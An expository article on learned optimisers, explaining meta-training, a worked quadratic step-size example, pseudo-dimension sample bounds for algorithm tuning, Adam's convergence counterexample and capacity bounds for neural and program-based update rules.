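# Searching over learning algorithms: why the behaviour of learned optimisers resists formal analysis

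## What it means to search over learning algorithms

Training a machine learning model means changing its parameters, the numbers that determine how it behaves, to reduce a loss, which measures how badly the model does on its data. The procedure that makes these changes is called the optimiser. People designed nearly all the optimisers in everyday use. Stochastic gradient descent takes small steps downhill on the loss. Adam, the usual default for neural networks, does the same but rescales each step using running averages of past gradients. Rules like these fit in a few lines, and their designers mostly found them by analysing simple problems or using rules of thumb.

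Since the late 1980s, a smaller line of research has used search to design optimisers. Researchers define a large set of possible optimisers, have a computer try them on sample training problems, and keep whichever does best. The result is a learned optimiser. Its update rule, the formula or program that turns gradients into the next parameter change, comes from the search and not from a person. The rule may be a short program or a neural network, and in the second case the optimiser is called a neural optimiser. Such rules often do well on problems like the ones in the search. Their behaviour on other problems is much harder to predict than that of gradient descent, and a problem with one parameter is enough to show why.

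### Two nested loops

A task is one training problem: a loss function $f$, the data behind it, and a starting point $x_0$ for the parameters. Inner training is one run of an optimiser on one task. At step $t$ the optimiser receives the gradient $g_t = \nabla f(x_t)$, the direction in which the loss rises fastest, and moves the parameters:

$$x_{t+1} = x_t - u(g_t, h_t; \theta)$$

Here $u$ is the update rule, $h_t$ is whatever the optimiser has stored from earlier steps, such as a running average of gradients, and $\theta$ is the optimiser's own settings, which stay fixed during the run. Plain gradient descent stores nothing and has one setting, the step size $s$, so $u = s\,g_t$. *Practical Tradeoffs Between Memory, Compute, and Performance in Learned Optimizers* (Metz, Freeman and colleagues, 2022) describes any optimiser as a pair of functions. One sets up the stored state, and the other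 maps the old parameters, gradient and state to new parameters and state. Both Adam and a neural network optimiser fit this description.

Meta-training is the outer loop, and it changes $\theta$. It draws tasks from a task distribution $\mathcal D$, runs inner training on each for $T$ steps, scores the runs and adjusts $\theta$ to improve the score:

$$\theta^\ast = \arg\min_\theta \; \mathbb E_{f \sim \mathcal D}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{T} w_t\, f(x_t)\Big]$$

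The expected loss on the right is the meta-objective, the $T$ steps form the unroll, and the weights $w_t$ set how much each step's loss counts. With $w_T = 1$ and all other weights at zero, only the final loss counts. Andrychowicz, Denil and colleagues (2016), in *Learning to learn by gradient descent by gradient descent*, weighted all steps equally, because with the final loss alone, only the last step supplies a training signal. Huang, Thérien and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Long-Horizon Learning for Learned Optimization*, start from essentially the same objective. Both groups ran the outer minimisation with a hand-designed optimiser (Adam and its variant AdamW).

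### An example with a formula

Take tasks with a single parameter and the loss $f(x) = a x^2/2$, where the curvature $a > 0$ sets how steep the bowl is. The gradient is $ax$, so gradient descent gives

$$x_{t+1} = x_t - s\,a\,x_t = (1 - sa)\,x_t .$$

Every step multiplies $x$ by the same factor. If that factor lies between $-1$ and $1$, which happens exactly when $0 < sa < 2$, $x$ shrinks towards the minimum at zero. The Distill article *Why Momentum Really Works* derives the same condition for quadratics with any number of parameters by treating each direction of curvature as a separate one-parameter problem.

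Now suppose that the task distribution contains two tasks, $a = 1$ and $a = 4$, and that the search can choose only $s$. The factors are $1 - s$ and $1 - 4s$. A small step makes slow progress on the shallow task, but a large one overshoots on the steep task. The larger factor in absolute value is minimised when $1 - s = 4s - 1$, which gives $s = 0.4$. Each step then multiplies $x$ by 0.6 on the shallow task and −0.6 on the steep one, so ten steps shrink it from 1 to about 0.006 in size on both. On a new task with $a = 6$, the factor is $1 - 2.4 = -1.4$, so $x$ runs through 1, −1.4, 1.96, −2.74 and reaches about 29 after ten steps. This failure is predictable from the formula, since $x$ diverges whenever $a$ exceeds $2/s = 5$.

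The value 0.4 is the best choice in the worst case, but the meta-objective is an average, so its best $s$ may differ. Suppose each run starts from $x_0 = 1$ and the meta-objective is the final loss averaged over the two tasks. With an unroll of one step, the best $s$ is about 0.26, which puts the limit at 7.6, and the task with $a = 6$ converges. With an unroll of three steps, the best $s$ is about 0.34, the limit drops to 5.8, and the same task diverges. Longer unrolls push $s$ towards 0.4. The unroll length, a seemingly technical choice in meta-training, therefore determines whether the optimiser works on a task that the search never included. For gradient descent, a line of algebra is enough to check this.

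This still holds when the optimiser stores state. Momentum, an old improvement on gradient descent, keeps a decaying sum of gradients, $z_{t+1} = \beta z_t + g_t$, and steps by $s\,z_{t+1}$. *Why Momentum Really Works* gives the condition for convergence as $0 < sa < 2 + 2\beta$. Tuned as well as possible for the same two tasks, momentum in the long run multiplies the error by 1/3 per step, compared with 0.6 for gradient descent, and it again converges only for $a$ below 5.

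Nor is it fatal that a search picked the rule. Harrison, Metz and Sohl-Dickstein (2022), in *A Closer Look at Learned Optimization*, analyse quadratics with many parameters in which meta-training chooses a whole matrix $P$ that multiplies the gradient, on top of an ordinary gradient step of size $\alpha$. If $H$ is the matrix of curvatures, each step multiplies the parameters, apart from noise, by

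$$A = I - (\alpha I + P)H ,$$

and training is stable when every eigenvalue of $A$ is smaller than 1 in absolute value. For a symmetric $P$ it is enough that its eigenvalues lie strictly between $-\alpha$ and $2/\lambda_{\max}(H) - \alpha$, where $\lambda_{\max}(H)$ is the steepest curvature. The matrix may have thousands of learned entries and anyone can still check it, because the update is linear in the gradient.

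### The same example with a network

About the smallest neural network that could replace $s\,g$ is a single unit, $u(g) = \tanh(0.4\,g)$. For small gradients this is nearly gradient descent with step size 0.4, but the step never exceeds 1, however large the gradient. The factor by which $x$ shrinks now depends on $x$. On the task with $a = 6$, a run that starts far from zero moves toward it by about one unit per step, but near zero every step overshoots. The run ends up alternating between roughly 0.33 and −0.33 forever, so it neither converges nor diverges.

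This case can still be analysed by hand. A rule without stored state brings $x$ closer to zero at every step of this task exactly when $u(g)$ lies strictly between 0 and $2g/a$ for every non-zero gradient, which can be checked by plotting one curve. Realistic neural optimisers cannot be reduced to such a curve. Metz and colleagues propose a small network that takes 39 input features for each parameter of the model, including running averages over several time spans. Andrychowicz and colleagues used an LSTM, a recurrent network with a built-in memory, with two layers of 20 units and a separate memory for every parameter it trains. The parameters and all these memories then evolve together under a nonlinear map. The eigenvalue test applies only close to a resting point, and no formula is available for determining from the weights which tasks the optimiser converges on.

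The default is then to run the optimiser and observe what it does, but we learn less from each run than we would with gradient descent. If gradient descent diverges on a quadratic from one generic starting point, it diverges from practically all of them, because each step multiplies the error by the same factors everywhere. A nonlinear rule can converge from one starting point and cycle from another. Andrychowicz and colleagues trained their LSTM optimiser on a small image classifier with 20 hidden units and smooth (sigmoid) activations. They found by experiment that it still beat the hand-designed optimisers when they doubled the units or added a layer, but failed when they changed the activation function to ReLU, which has a kink at zero.

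### How large the search space can be

The search space is the set of all optimisers that meta-training could return. The smallest spaces cover a few hyperparameters of a known rule, such as the step size. Metz and colleagues searched a larger space of this kind for their strongest hand-designed baseline, an Adam variant with eight settings, trying 1,000 random combinations per task. Chandra, Meijer and colleagues (2019), in *Gradient Descent*, adjust the hyperparameters themselves by gradient descent, then the hyperparameters of that procedure, and so on. All these searches return a known formula with new numbers. Learning theory can often bound how many sample tasks are needed to choose those numbers reliably, using the pseudo-dimension, a measure of how flexible a set of functions is.

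The search space is much larger when $\theta$ stands for the weights of a neural update rule. The number of weights can stay modest because the same network is usually applied to every parameter of the model; the network with 39 inputs has 197 weights. Even so, random search works poorly in that many dimensions, so researchers follow gradients of the meta-objective or estimates of them, which can become unstable over long unrolls. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2021) point out in their survey *Learning to Optimize* that neural networks can in theory approximate any function, so the search may find rules unlike any in the textbooks. They also note that these rules lack convergence guarantees and need many training tasks.

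The set of all programs in some language is larger still. A toy language with 50 possible instructions per line already allows about $10^{34}$ programs of 20 lines. Hochreiter, Younger and Conwell (2001) explain in *Learning To Learn Using Gradient Descent* that the output of a discrete program is not differentiable, so gradients cannot improve the program and only deduction or evolution (mutate, test, select) can.

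These spaces have no sharp boundaries. Metz and colleagues see "no formal difference" between choosing hyperparameters and meta-training a network, and one of their designs, an LSTM that sets Adam's learning rate and three other settings during training, falls between the two. At the most expressive end, as Hochreiter and colleagues note, a large enough recurrent network can emulate a Turing machine and hence any program. The formula for $\theta^\ast$ is the same in every space, but knowing $\theta^\ast$ lets us conclude much less about $u$ once the rule is no longer a familiar formula with parameters to fill in.

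### Early history

In *Metalearning Machines Learn to Learn (1987-)*, Schmidhuber (2020) dates his first work on the subject to his 1987 diploma thesis. The thesis treats every problem as at least two problems, solving it and improving the strategy for solving it, and Schmidhuber admitted that the computers of the day were too weak for what he had in mind. Andrychowicz and colleagues trace several strands of work that followed in the 1990s. Bengio and co-workers learned simple parametric update rules. Schmidhuber studied networks that modify their own weights, an approach so general that the learning rules were very hard to train. Cotter and Conwell showed that a recurrent network with frozen weights can still change its behaviour as a learner does.

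Hochreiter and colleagues used gradient descent instead of evolution, which let them search much larger systems. They fed a recurrent network examples from one function after another, giving it the correct answer to the previous example each time, and penalised its errors. To score well, the network therefore had to learn each new function quickly. Simpler recurrent networks failed even on Boolean functions of two inputs, but an LSTM succeeded. An LSTM with 5,373 weights, trained on 128 quadratic functions, could approximate a new quadratic function after 35 examples. This system had no separate update rule that a person could extract and inspect, because the learner and the model it was learning were both in the network's changing activations.

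In 2016, Andrychowicz and colleagues again separated the optimiser from the model it trains. Their LSTM receives the model's gradients and outputs changes to the model's parameters, as in the inner-loop formula above. On random ten-parameter quadratics, it clearly beat gradient descent, RMSprop, Adam and Nesterov's accelerated method, even though each of these had a step size tuned for the problem.

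Neural optimisers have since become competitive at moderate scale. Huang and colleagues meta-trained theirs on four tiny image tasks in under seven hours on one high-end graphics processor. Their best optimiser reached a lower loss than AdamW and Muon, a newer hand-designed optimiser, on language models with 30 million and 124 million parameters. Muon still did better at 1.3 billion parameters, and Huang and colleagues concede that their optimisers transfer less well across model sizes than strong hand-designed ones.

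### Three questions about an optimiser

"It works" can mean that an optimiser does well on average on tasks like those it was trained on. The meta-objective targets this average performance, which can be measured on fresh tasks from the same distribution. "It works" can also mean that the optimiser is stable, or converges, on every problem in a defined class, such as all quadratics with curvature below 5. This is a worst-case guarantee, and it requires a proof because no number of test runs can establish it. What the optimiser computes internally is a third question, about mechanism rather than performance. For gradient descent with $s = 0.4$, all three answers follow from that one number, whereas a neural optimiser requires a separate source for each.

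Nesterov's method is optimal in a worst-case sense, yet Chen and colleagues report in their survey that a learned optimiser can be faster on a suitable set of problems. In sparse signal recovery, learned methods needed about a tenth of the iterations of the classic ones on unseen problems from the training distribution. This is possible because worst-case optimality concerns the hardest problem of a class, which the training distribution may never contain. Chen and colleagues add that learned optimisers typically fail outside their training distribution. Harrison and colleagues note that learned optimisers often diverge when merely run for more steps than in meta-training.

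A guarantee is also of little use if average performance is poor. Gradient descent with step size $s = 0.001$ converges on every quadratic with curvature below 2,000, but it takes about 700 steps to halve the error when the curvature $a$ is 1.

We can read every weight of a neural optimiser without knowing how it works. A step size of 0.4 has a known role in a known formula, but a list of 197 weights comes with no such interpretation. Finding one would also help in analysing convergence. If somebody showed that a network behaves like gradient descent with momentum over some range of gradients, the condition $0 < sa < 2 + 2\beta$ would become a usable guide to convergence, to the extent that the match is close and the run stays within that range.

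## What theory can prove when only a few settings are searched

Meta-training keeps the step size that did best on its sample tasks. Some of that success may be luck, because one of many candidates can happen to do well on thirty sample tasks and then do badly on the next. When the search covers only a few settings of a known formula, learning theory can give a number of sample tasks that makes such luck unlikely. *A PAC Approach to Application-Specific Algorithm Selection* (Gupta and Roughgarden, 2015) set out the framework that most of this work uses. The framework covers sorting programs and scheduling rules as well as gradient descent, and the field that grew out of it is called data-driven algorithm design.

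### Choosing from a sample

The framework has a set $\mathcal A$ of algorithms (the search space), an unknown distribution $\mathcal D$ of problems, and a cost between 0 and $H$ for each algorithm on each problem, such as the number of steps it takes. The best algorithm in $\mathcal A$ has the lowest expected cost under $\mathcal D$. The learner draws $m$ sample problems from $\mathcal D$ and keeps the algorithm with the lowest average cost on them. We want $m$ large enough that, for any $\mathcal D$, the chosen algorithm's expected cost exceeds the best one's by at most $\epsilon$ with probability at least $1-\delta$. This guarantee compares the chosen algorithm only with others in $\mathcal A$, so it holds even if all of them are poor.

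The pseudo-dimension measures how easily a family of algorithms can produce a good score on a sample by luck. Given $m$ problems and a cost threshold for each, every algorithm produces a pattern of $m$ labels, "above" or "not above". The family shatters those problems if, for some choice of thresholds, its algorithms produce all $2^m$ patterns. If cost is running time, shattering two problems requires one algorithm that is slow on both, one that is fast on both, one slow only on the first and one slow only on the second. The pseudo-dimension $d$ is the size of the largest set of problems that the family shatters, or infinity if there is no largest set. A family that shatters its whole sample can fit any pattern of results there, so a good score on the sample is weak evidence about the next problem.

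A standard theorem turns $d$ into a number of samples. If

$$m \ge k\left(\frac{H}{\epsilon}\right)^2\left(d + \ln\frac1\delta\right)$$

for a fixed constant $k$, then with probability at least $1-\delta$ the sample average of every algorithm in the family lies within $\epsilon$ of its expected cost. Picking the lowest sample average then loses at most $2\epsilon$, because the chosen algorithm may look better than it is by $\epsilon$ and the truly best one may look worse by $\epsilon$. The bound holds for all members at once, so the method of search does not matter. For a finite family, $d$ is at most $\log_2|\mathcal A|$, since $2^d$ patterns need $2^d$ different algorithms. A million candidate step sizes therefore have a pseudo-dimension of at most 19.

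### Counting intervals for greedy heuristics

Infinite families of algorithms need a different argument. Gupta and Roughgarden's clearest case is the knapsack problem, where the goal is to pack items with values $v_i$ and sizes $s_i$ into a limited space to maximise their total value. A greedy heuristic scores the items and packs them in order of score, skipping any that no longer fit. The score $v_i/s_i^{\rho}$ gives one heuristic for each $\rho \ge 0$, ranking items by value alone at $\rho = 0$ and by value per unit of size at $\rho = 1$.

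Two items of different sizes tie at no more than one value of $\rho$. For example, an item worth 10 with size 4 ties with an item worth 6 with size 1 at $\rho \approx 0.37$. The heuristic ranks the first item higher below that value and the second higher above it. A run depends on $\rho$ only through such comparisons. With $m$ problems of $n$ items each, there are at most $(mn)^2$ pairs to compare, so the ties divide the possible values of $\rho$ into at most $(mn)^2+1$ intervals. Within each interval, all the heuristics make the same choices on all $m$ problems and so produce the same labels.

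Shattering needs $2^m$ patterns, so it is impossible once $2^m$ exceeds $(mn)^2+1$. With 100 items per problem this happens at $m = 23$, so the pseudo-dimension is at most 22. In general it grows only like $\log n$. Gupta and Roughgarden extend the count to scores that tie up to $\kappa$ times per pair and to heuristics that update an item's attributes during the run, so that each item has up to $\beta$ different sets of attributes. The pseudo-dimension is then $O(\log(\kappa\beta n))$. The proof also yields a search procedure, because trying one $\rho$ from each interval is as good as trying every $\rho$. A plain grid could miss the best heuristic, since arbitrarily close values of $\rho$ can lead to completely different packings.

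The guarantee depends on new problems coming from the same distribution as the sample. Gupta and Roughgarden show how learning can fail without this condition, using a similar one-parameter family of heuristics for choosing non-adjacent vertices of a graph to maximise their total weight. They construct a sequence of graphs on which the heuristic succeeds only if $\rho$ lies in a narrow interval, with each new interval inside the previous one. Some $\rho$ works on the whole sequence, but a learner that sees the graphs one by one has at most about a $1/n$ chance of success on each new graph, even though the family's pseudo-dimension is only $O(\log n)$.

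### Tuning the step size of gradient descent

For gradient descent, each problem is a task. The family contains one algorithm for each step size $s$ in a fixed interval, and the cost is the number of steps until the run stops. Gupta and Roughgarden place the minimum at zero and assume the following.

- The function $f$ is convex and $L$-smooth, meaning that $\|\nabla f(x) - \nabla f(y)\| \le L\|x-y\|$ for all $x$ and $y$. For a quadratic, $L$ is the steepest curvature.
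- Starting points are bounded: $\|x_0\| \le Z$.
- Every step makes guaranteed progress: for some known $c$ between 0 and 1, $\|x - s\nabla f(x)\| \le (1-c)\|x\|$ for every $x$ and every $s$ in the interval.

The last two assumptions bound the length of a run. After $j$ steps the distance to the minimum is at most $(1-c)^jZ$, which falls to a tolerance $\nu$ within

$$H = \frac{\log(\nu/Z)}{\log(1-c)}$$

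steps. (The algorithm as they write it tests the size of the gradient, whereas their proof tests the distance. Jiao, Liu and Chen (2024), in *Learning complexity of gradient descent and conjugate gradient algorithms*, put $LZ$ in place of $Z$, which fits the gradient test.)

The main part of the proof compares two runs from the same starting point with step sizes $s < s'$. Let $r_j$ be the distance between them after $j$ steps, and let $D = \max\{1, Ls-1\}$. Then

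$$r_{j+1} \le D\,r_j + (s'-s)\,LZ(1-c)^j .$$

The first term is the existing gap, which one step of gradient descent magnifies by at most $D$. Convexity and smoothness together guarantee this, and without smoothness the magnification has no limit. The second term is the new gap that arises because one run takes slightly longer steps. It shrinks over time because guaranteed progress brings both runs towards the minimum, where gradients are small. Adding up the terms gives $r_j \le (s'-s)D^jLZ/c$. If the step sizes differ by no more than

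$$K = \frac{\nu c^2}{LZ}\,D^{-H},$$

the runs are at most $c\nu$ apart when the faster one reaches the tolerance. The slower run is then within $(1+c)\nu$ of the minimum. If it is still outside the tolerance, its next step removes at least $c\nu$ and brings it inside. The two costs differ by one step at most. This is nearly a Lipschitz condition (a limit on how fast the cost can change with $s$), although not quite one, since a count of steps has to jump. Guaranteed progress is essential here as well, because a run that just missed the tolerance could otherwise go on for much longer.

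A finite grid of step sizes with spacing $K$, where $K$ is computed for the largest step size in the interval, can therefore represent the whole interval. The logarithm of the number of grid points bounds the grid's pseudo-dimension and is of order $H$, ignoring smaller factors. By the theorem on sample averages, about $H^3/\epsilon^2$ sample tasks are then enough to find a step size that needs, in expectation, at most $1+\epsilon$ more steps than the best one. The extra 1 comes from using a grid. One of the three factors of $H$ comes from $D^{-H}$ and disappears if every step size is at most $2/L$, because $D$ is then 1.

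For quadratics with curvatures between 1 and 4, step sizes between 0.1 and 0.4, $Z=1$ and $\nu = 0.01$, guaranteed progress holds with $c = 0.1$, so $H$ is about 44 steps. The grid spacing is 0.000025, which gives about 12,000 step sizes and a pseudo-dimension of at most 13. For $\epsilon = 1$ and $\delta = 0.05$, the bound is about 31,000 sample tasks times the constant $k$. This is a lot of data for choosing a single step size, which simple algebra can supply. The bound is so large partly because it must hold for every distribution over such tasks.

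### One parameter can be too many

Gupta and Roughgarden also study the same family, gradient descent with one step size, on unrestricted functions. In an appendix they describe functions on a plane where every run starts on a slope. The first step moves the run along a straight line, and the step size determines where on that line it lands. A winding border divides the landing area into a flat part and a sloping part. A run that lands on the flat part stops after one step because the gradient there is zero, while a run that lands on the sloping part continues for many more.

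The border can cross the line at any finite set of points. Eight step sizes, one for each subset of the tasks, are therefore enough to shatter three tasks. Each task's border is drawn so that a step size lands on the slope exactly when its subset includes that task, and every pattern of fast and slow runs then occurs. The same construction works for any number of tasks, so the pseudo-dimension is infinite and the theorem on sample averages gives no finite number of samples. Gupta and Roughgarden add that slight modifications make all these functions $L$-smooth, so assuming smoothness alone does not restore the guarantee.

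Whether a family of algorithms is tractable depends on how often an algorithm's performance can change as its settings vary, not on the number of parameters. How often it can change depends on the tasks as much as on the algorithm. A step size stored in 32 bits has at most $2^{32}$ values, so the pseudo-dimension cannot exceed 32, but this limit comes from the number format and would hold for any one-parameter family, however erratic.

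A simple family may contain no good algorithm. Gupta and Roughgarden study sorting programs that distribute $n$ numbers into buckets and then sort each bucket. The pseudo-dimension of a suitable family of such programs grows only slightly faster than $n$. If the numbers are drawn independently of one another, the family contains a program whose expected running time is within a constant factor of the best possible. For lists whose entries may depend on one another, they remark in a footnote that no class of sorting algorithms with polynomial pseudo-dimension is near-optimal in this sense for every input distribution. They do not write out the proof, but point to an earlier lower bound on memory that can be adapted. Any class that contains a near-optimal sorting program for every distribution is therefore too rich for these sample bounds to stay polynomial.

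### Piecewise structure and non-convex tasks

Later work replaced separate proofs for each algorithm with a general one. Balcan, Kingsford and colleagues (2019), in *How much data is sufficient to learn high-performing algorithms?*, fix a problem and look at performance as a function of the settings, which they call the dual function. For the knapsack heuristics this function is constant on each interval of $\rho$ and jumps at the ties. More generally, suppose that for every problem at most $k$ boundaries divide the space of settings into regions, and that performance follows a simple function within each region. Then

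$$d = O\big((P+V)\ln(P+V) + V\ln k\big),$$

where $P$ measures the flexibility of the functions within regions and $V$ that of the boundaries. With one parameter and constant pieces, this reduces to $O(\ln k)$. With $p$ parameters, flat boundaries and linear pieces, it is $O(p\ln(pk))$.

The theorem covers tools for aligning DNA sequences, predicting how RNA folds and running elections. It also recovers earlier bounds for integer programming, where solvers have over a hundred settings. Balcan and colleagues show that the theorem's bound cannot in general be improved by more than logarithmic factors. In one of their examples, a voting rule's dual functions have only two boundaries each, yet its pseudo-dimension grows in proportion to the number of voters because the boundaries lie in a space with one dimension per voter.

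For gradient descent, Jiao and colleagues keep the assumptions of convexity and guaranteed progress but measure performance by the sum of the distances from the minimum over the whole run. Because this sum varies continuously, the error can be made as small as the user likes, whereas an error of one step was previously unavoidable. They also study a version of the conjugate gradient method, which combines each new gradient with the previous direction, and obtain a bound of about $H^4/\epsilon^2$ samples.

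Sharma (2025), in *Gradient Descent with Provably Tuned Learning-rate Schedules*, drops convexity altogether and instead counts intervals of step sizes, much as the knapsack proof counts intervals of $\rho$. If $f$ is a polynomial of degree at most $\Delta$, each step of gradient descent combines polynomials, so the position after any number of steps is a polynomial in the step size $s$. For the one-parameter quadratic, the position after $t$ steps is $(1-sa)^t x_0$. The squared gradient is also a polynomial in $s$, so it can cross the stopping threshold only a limited number of times. Over $H$ steps, there are at most about $\Delta^H$ intervals on which the cost is constant. The pseudo-dimension is then of order $H\log\Delta$, and the number of samples needed is again about $H^3/\epsilon^2$. Runs that never converge receive the maximum cost $H$.

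The argument extends to functions made of polynomial pieces, which include the training loss of a ReLU network under squared error. For a network with $\ell$ layers and $k$ units, the bound is about $H^3\ell\log k/\epsilon^2$ tasks. With sigmoid or tanh units it rises to about $H^4k^4/\epsilon^2$. For piecewise polynomials, Sharma's bound is about $H^4/\epsilon^2$ samples to tune a separate step size for every step, and about $H^3/\epsilon^2$ to tune step size and momentum together. These results are consistent with the example of the winding border, because that border needs a polynomial of ever higher degree to separate more step sizes, whereas Sharma fixes a maximum degree in advance.

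These bounds still require many tasks. For runs of 1,000 steps and an error of 100 steps, $H^3/\epsilon^2$ is 100,000 tasks, before including the constant and the factors for the network. Fewer may be enough in practice, since these are upper bounds.

*Sample complexity of data-driven tuning of model hyperparameters in neural networks* (2025) covers model settings, such as a parameter that blends two activation functions, but Sharma notes that its techniques do not carry over to learning rates. *Provably Data-driven Multiple Hyper-parameter Tuning with Structured Loss Function* (2026) studies tuning several hyperparameters at once, again using the pseudo-dimension.

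### Adam and large step sizes

A bound on the number of samples does not say whether an optimiser converges. That takes a separate proof, and such proofs are hard to get right even for short rules that people wrote. Adam's running averages are $m_t$ for gradients and $v_t$ for squared gradients, and its full update rule is

$$m_t = \beta_1 m_{t-1} + (1-\beta_1)g_t, \qquad v_t = \beta_2 v_{t-1} + (1-\beta_2)g_t^2, \qquad x_{t+1} = x_t - \alpha_t\frac{m_t}{\sqrt{v_t}} .$$

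Kingma and Ba published Adam in 2015 with a proof that it converges on convex problems. In *On the Convergence of Adam and Beyond*, Reddi, Kale and Kumar (2019) showed that the proof wrongly assumes that the effective step size $\alpha_t/\sqrt{v_t}$ never grows. The step size can grow when recent gradients are small, because $v_t$ then shrinks.

Their counterexample has one parameter $x$ between −1 and 1. The loss is $Cx$ on every third step and $-x$ on the other two, with $C > 2$. The average loss over the cycle increases with $x$, so the best point is −1. With $C = 3$, $\beta_1 = 0$ and $\beta_2 = 0.1$, the large gradient immediately raises $v_t$, which shrinks the step, so Adam moves $x$ down by only about $1.05\alpha$. The two small gradients then move it up by about $0.76\alpha$ and $0.97\alpha$. $x$ therefore rises by about $0.68\alpha$ per cycle, and Adam ends up at +1, the worst point.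 Gradient descent moves $x$ down by $\alpha$ per cycle and reaches −1.

A $\beta_2$ of 0.1 is far from the recommended 0.999, and Reddi and colleagues agree that large values help. But they prove that for any fixed $\beta_1$ and $\beta_2$ with $\beta_1 < \sqrt{\beta_2}$, which includes the usual settings, there is a convex problem on which Adam fails to converge to the optimum. The proof constructs the problem after the settings are fixed, so it leaves open whether settings chosen to suit a given problem would work. A later paper is titled *Adam Can Converge Without Any Modification On Update Rules* (2022). Reddi and colleagues instead modify the rule. Their variant, AMSGrad, uses the largest $v_t$ so far in its denominator, so the effective step size cannot grow. Their convergence proof still requires $\beta_1$ to decrease over time, but in practice people keep it constant.

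Other attempts to analyse Adam rigorously have progressed slowly. *An improvement of the convergence proof of the ADAM-Optimizer* (2018) leaves one lemma of the original proof as a conjecture, because the attempt to prove it failed. New error analyses of Adam were still appearing in 2026, including *Uniform a priori bounds and error analysis*. That analysis assumes that gradients grow at least in proportion to the distance from some reference point, up to a constant, which excludes losses with flat regions far from that point.

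Theory does not fully explain even plain gradient descent. Textbook guarantees typically assume a step size below $2/L$, but Gupta and Roughgarden observe that people generally use much larger steps, which often lead to convergence in far fewer iterations than the step sizes that theory suggests. This is why they wanted to learn the step size from examples.

A convex function of one variable shows how this can happen. Let its gradient rise with slope 1 from $x = 0$ to $x = 1$, with slope 4 from there to 1.25, and with slope 1 again beyond, and let the function be symmetric about 0. Its largest curvature, $L$, is 4, so the classical limit $2/L$ on the step size is 0.5, but the curvature is that large only in two short stretches. With a step size of 1, a run from $x = 5$ goes to −0.75 and then exactly to 0, and a run from anywhere else also reaches 0 within two steps. The function meets all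 of Gupta and Roughgarden's assumptions for step sizes between 0.5 and 1, so their sampling theorem applies above the classical limit.

Neural networks satisfy neither the convexity assumption nor the guaranteed-progress assumption, and with ReLU units the gradient jumps at kinks, so no finite $L$ exists. Sharma cites recent work on logistic regression, a much simpler convex problem, where large steps speed up training even though they make the loss rise and fall along the way. For networks, Sharma's own theorem allows any step size, but it only bounds how the chosen one compares with the others. Finding out whether training converges at that step size still requires running it.

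## What is lost when the search covers networks or programs

Sampling bounds do not establish whether the chosen optimiser converges. For gradient descent on quadratics, a line of algebra settles the question, but a search over networks or programs returns a rule with no such formula, so its behaviour has to be determined in some other way.

### How to know that an optimiser has a property

There are three ways to know that the optimiser a search returned has a given property, such as converging on every quadratic with curvature below 5. Every optimiser in the search space may have the property, so the result has it however the search went. The meta-objective may reward the property, so that optimisers without it score badly and the search discards them. Or somebody may check the returned optimiser, by proof or by testing.

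In a search over positive step sizes up to 0.4, every rule converges on every quadratic with curvature below 5. As noted earlier, one run of a rule also shows how a run from any other starting point would go. Every rule in the search space has both properties, so nobody needs to test for them, even though the meta-objective doesn't reward them.

Now let the search cover networks of four ReLU units, each of which outputs its input if that is positive and zero otherwise. One such network computes the update rule

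$$u(g) = \begin{cases} 0.4\,g & \text{if } |g| \le 4,\\ 5.6 - g & \text{if } g > 4,\\ -5.6 - g & \text{if } g < -4. \end{cases}$$

On the two earlier training tasks, with curvatures 1 and 4 and a start at $x_0 = 1$, the gradient never exceeds 4 in size. The network therefore takes exactly the same steps as gradient descent with step size 0.4 and gets the same score for any unroll length. But if the steeper task starts at $x_0 = 2$, $x$ goes to 4.4, 16.4 and 76.4 and keeps growing. On that task the rule converges from every starting point smaller than 1.4 in size and diverges from every larger one.

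Adding a run from $x_0 = 2$ to meta-training would expose the problem with this particular network, but it would not help in general. Any finite set of runs has a largest gradient, and there is another network of the same size whose output bends just beyond it. The search space contains both rules that converge and rules that do not, so belonging to it does not guarantee that the returned optimiser converges. The meta-objective depends only on what happens during the sampled runs. The only evidence about the optimiser's behaviour is therefore its score, to the extent that the sample is representative, and any checks made afterwards.

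Even in a large search space, all members share the properties that the design guarantees, and only the others are lost. If a network's output passes through a tanh, no step can exceed 1, whatever the weights. Renumbering the parameters does not affect training if the same network handles each one separately. Researchers have also built search spaces in which every rule converges.

### Capacity bounds for networks and programs

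Scoring works if good results on the sample tasks carry over to new tasks from the same distribution. The pseudo-dimension says how many tasks this takes, and it stays finite for networks. The relevant theorem is by Goldberg and Jerrum (1995), and Pestov (2008), in *Lower Bounds on Performance of Metric Tree Indexing Schemes*, quotes it in full. Consider a program that reads an input and $d$ real-valued parameters, performs at most $t$ operations and outputs 0 or 1. The operations it may use are addition, subtraction, multiplication, division, jumps that depend on comparing two numbers, and the output itself. Varying the parameters gives a family of yes-or-no functions, and the VC dimension of this family is at most

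$$4d(t+2).$$

The VC dimension, the counterpart of the pseudo-dimension for yes-or-no functions, is the largest number of inputs on which the family produces every possible pattern of answers. *On rates of convergence for sample average approximations without smoothness* (2026), citing a textbook by Anthony and Bartlett, gives the version for real-valued scores. If $t$ operations are enough to compute a score and compare it with a threshold, the same expression bounds the pseudo-dimension.

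For a learned optimiser, the input is a task, the $d$ parameters are the optimiser's weights, and the program runs all of inner training and then compares the final loss with a threshold. Applying a network of 1,000 weights to 500 model parameters for 1,000 steps takes about $10^9$ operations, not counting those needed to compute the gradients. The bound is then about $4\times10^{12}$.

The proof resembles the counting of intervals for step sizes. On a fixed task, every number the program computes is a ratio of polynomials in the weights, and the answer can change only where one of these crosses a boundary. *Generalization Bounds for Data-Driven Numerical Linear Algebra* (2022) gives the bound as $O(d\log(\Delta p))$, where $\Delta$ is the highest degree and $p$ is the number of different conditions the program can test. Both are at most $2^t$ for a program that runs for $t$ operations, so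 the bound is at most $O(dt)$. Using $\Delta$ and $p$ directly gives a tighter bound when the degree grows slowly. For example, multiplying a vector by a matrix $q$ times gives a degree of only $q+1$, so the bound grows like $\log q$. The improvement is smaller for neural optimisers, because each step feeds the previous step's results back through the network, which multiplies the degree.

The table applies the theorem on sample averages to several search spaces. It shows how many sample tasks are enough to ensure, with 95% confidence, that every optimiser's sample average differs from its true average by at most a tenth of the maximum cost. The figures in the last column need multiplying by the theorem's constant $k$.

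| Search space | Bound on the pseudo-dimension | Sample tasks (times $k$) |
|---|---|---|
| The earlier grid of 12,000 step sizes | 13 | 1,600 |
| Programs of 20 lines, 50 possible instructions per line | 112 | 11,500 |
| Networks with 1,000 weights of 32 bits each | 32,000 | 3.2 million |
| The same networks with real-valued weights, $10^9$ operations | $4\times10^{12}$ | $4\times10^{14}$ |
| The same, with exponentials allowed (as in tanh units) | $1.2\times10^{24}$ | $1.2\times10^{26}$ |

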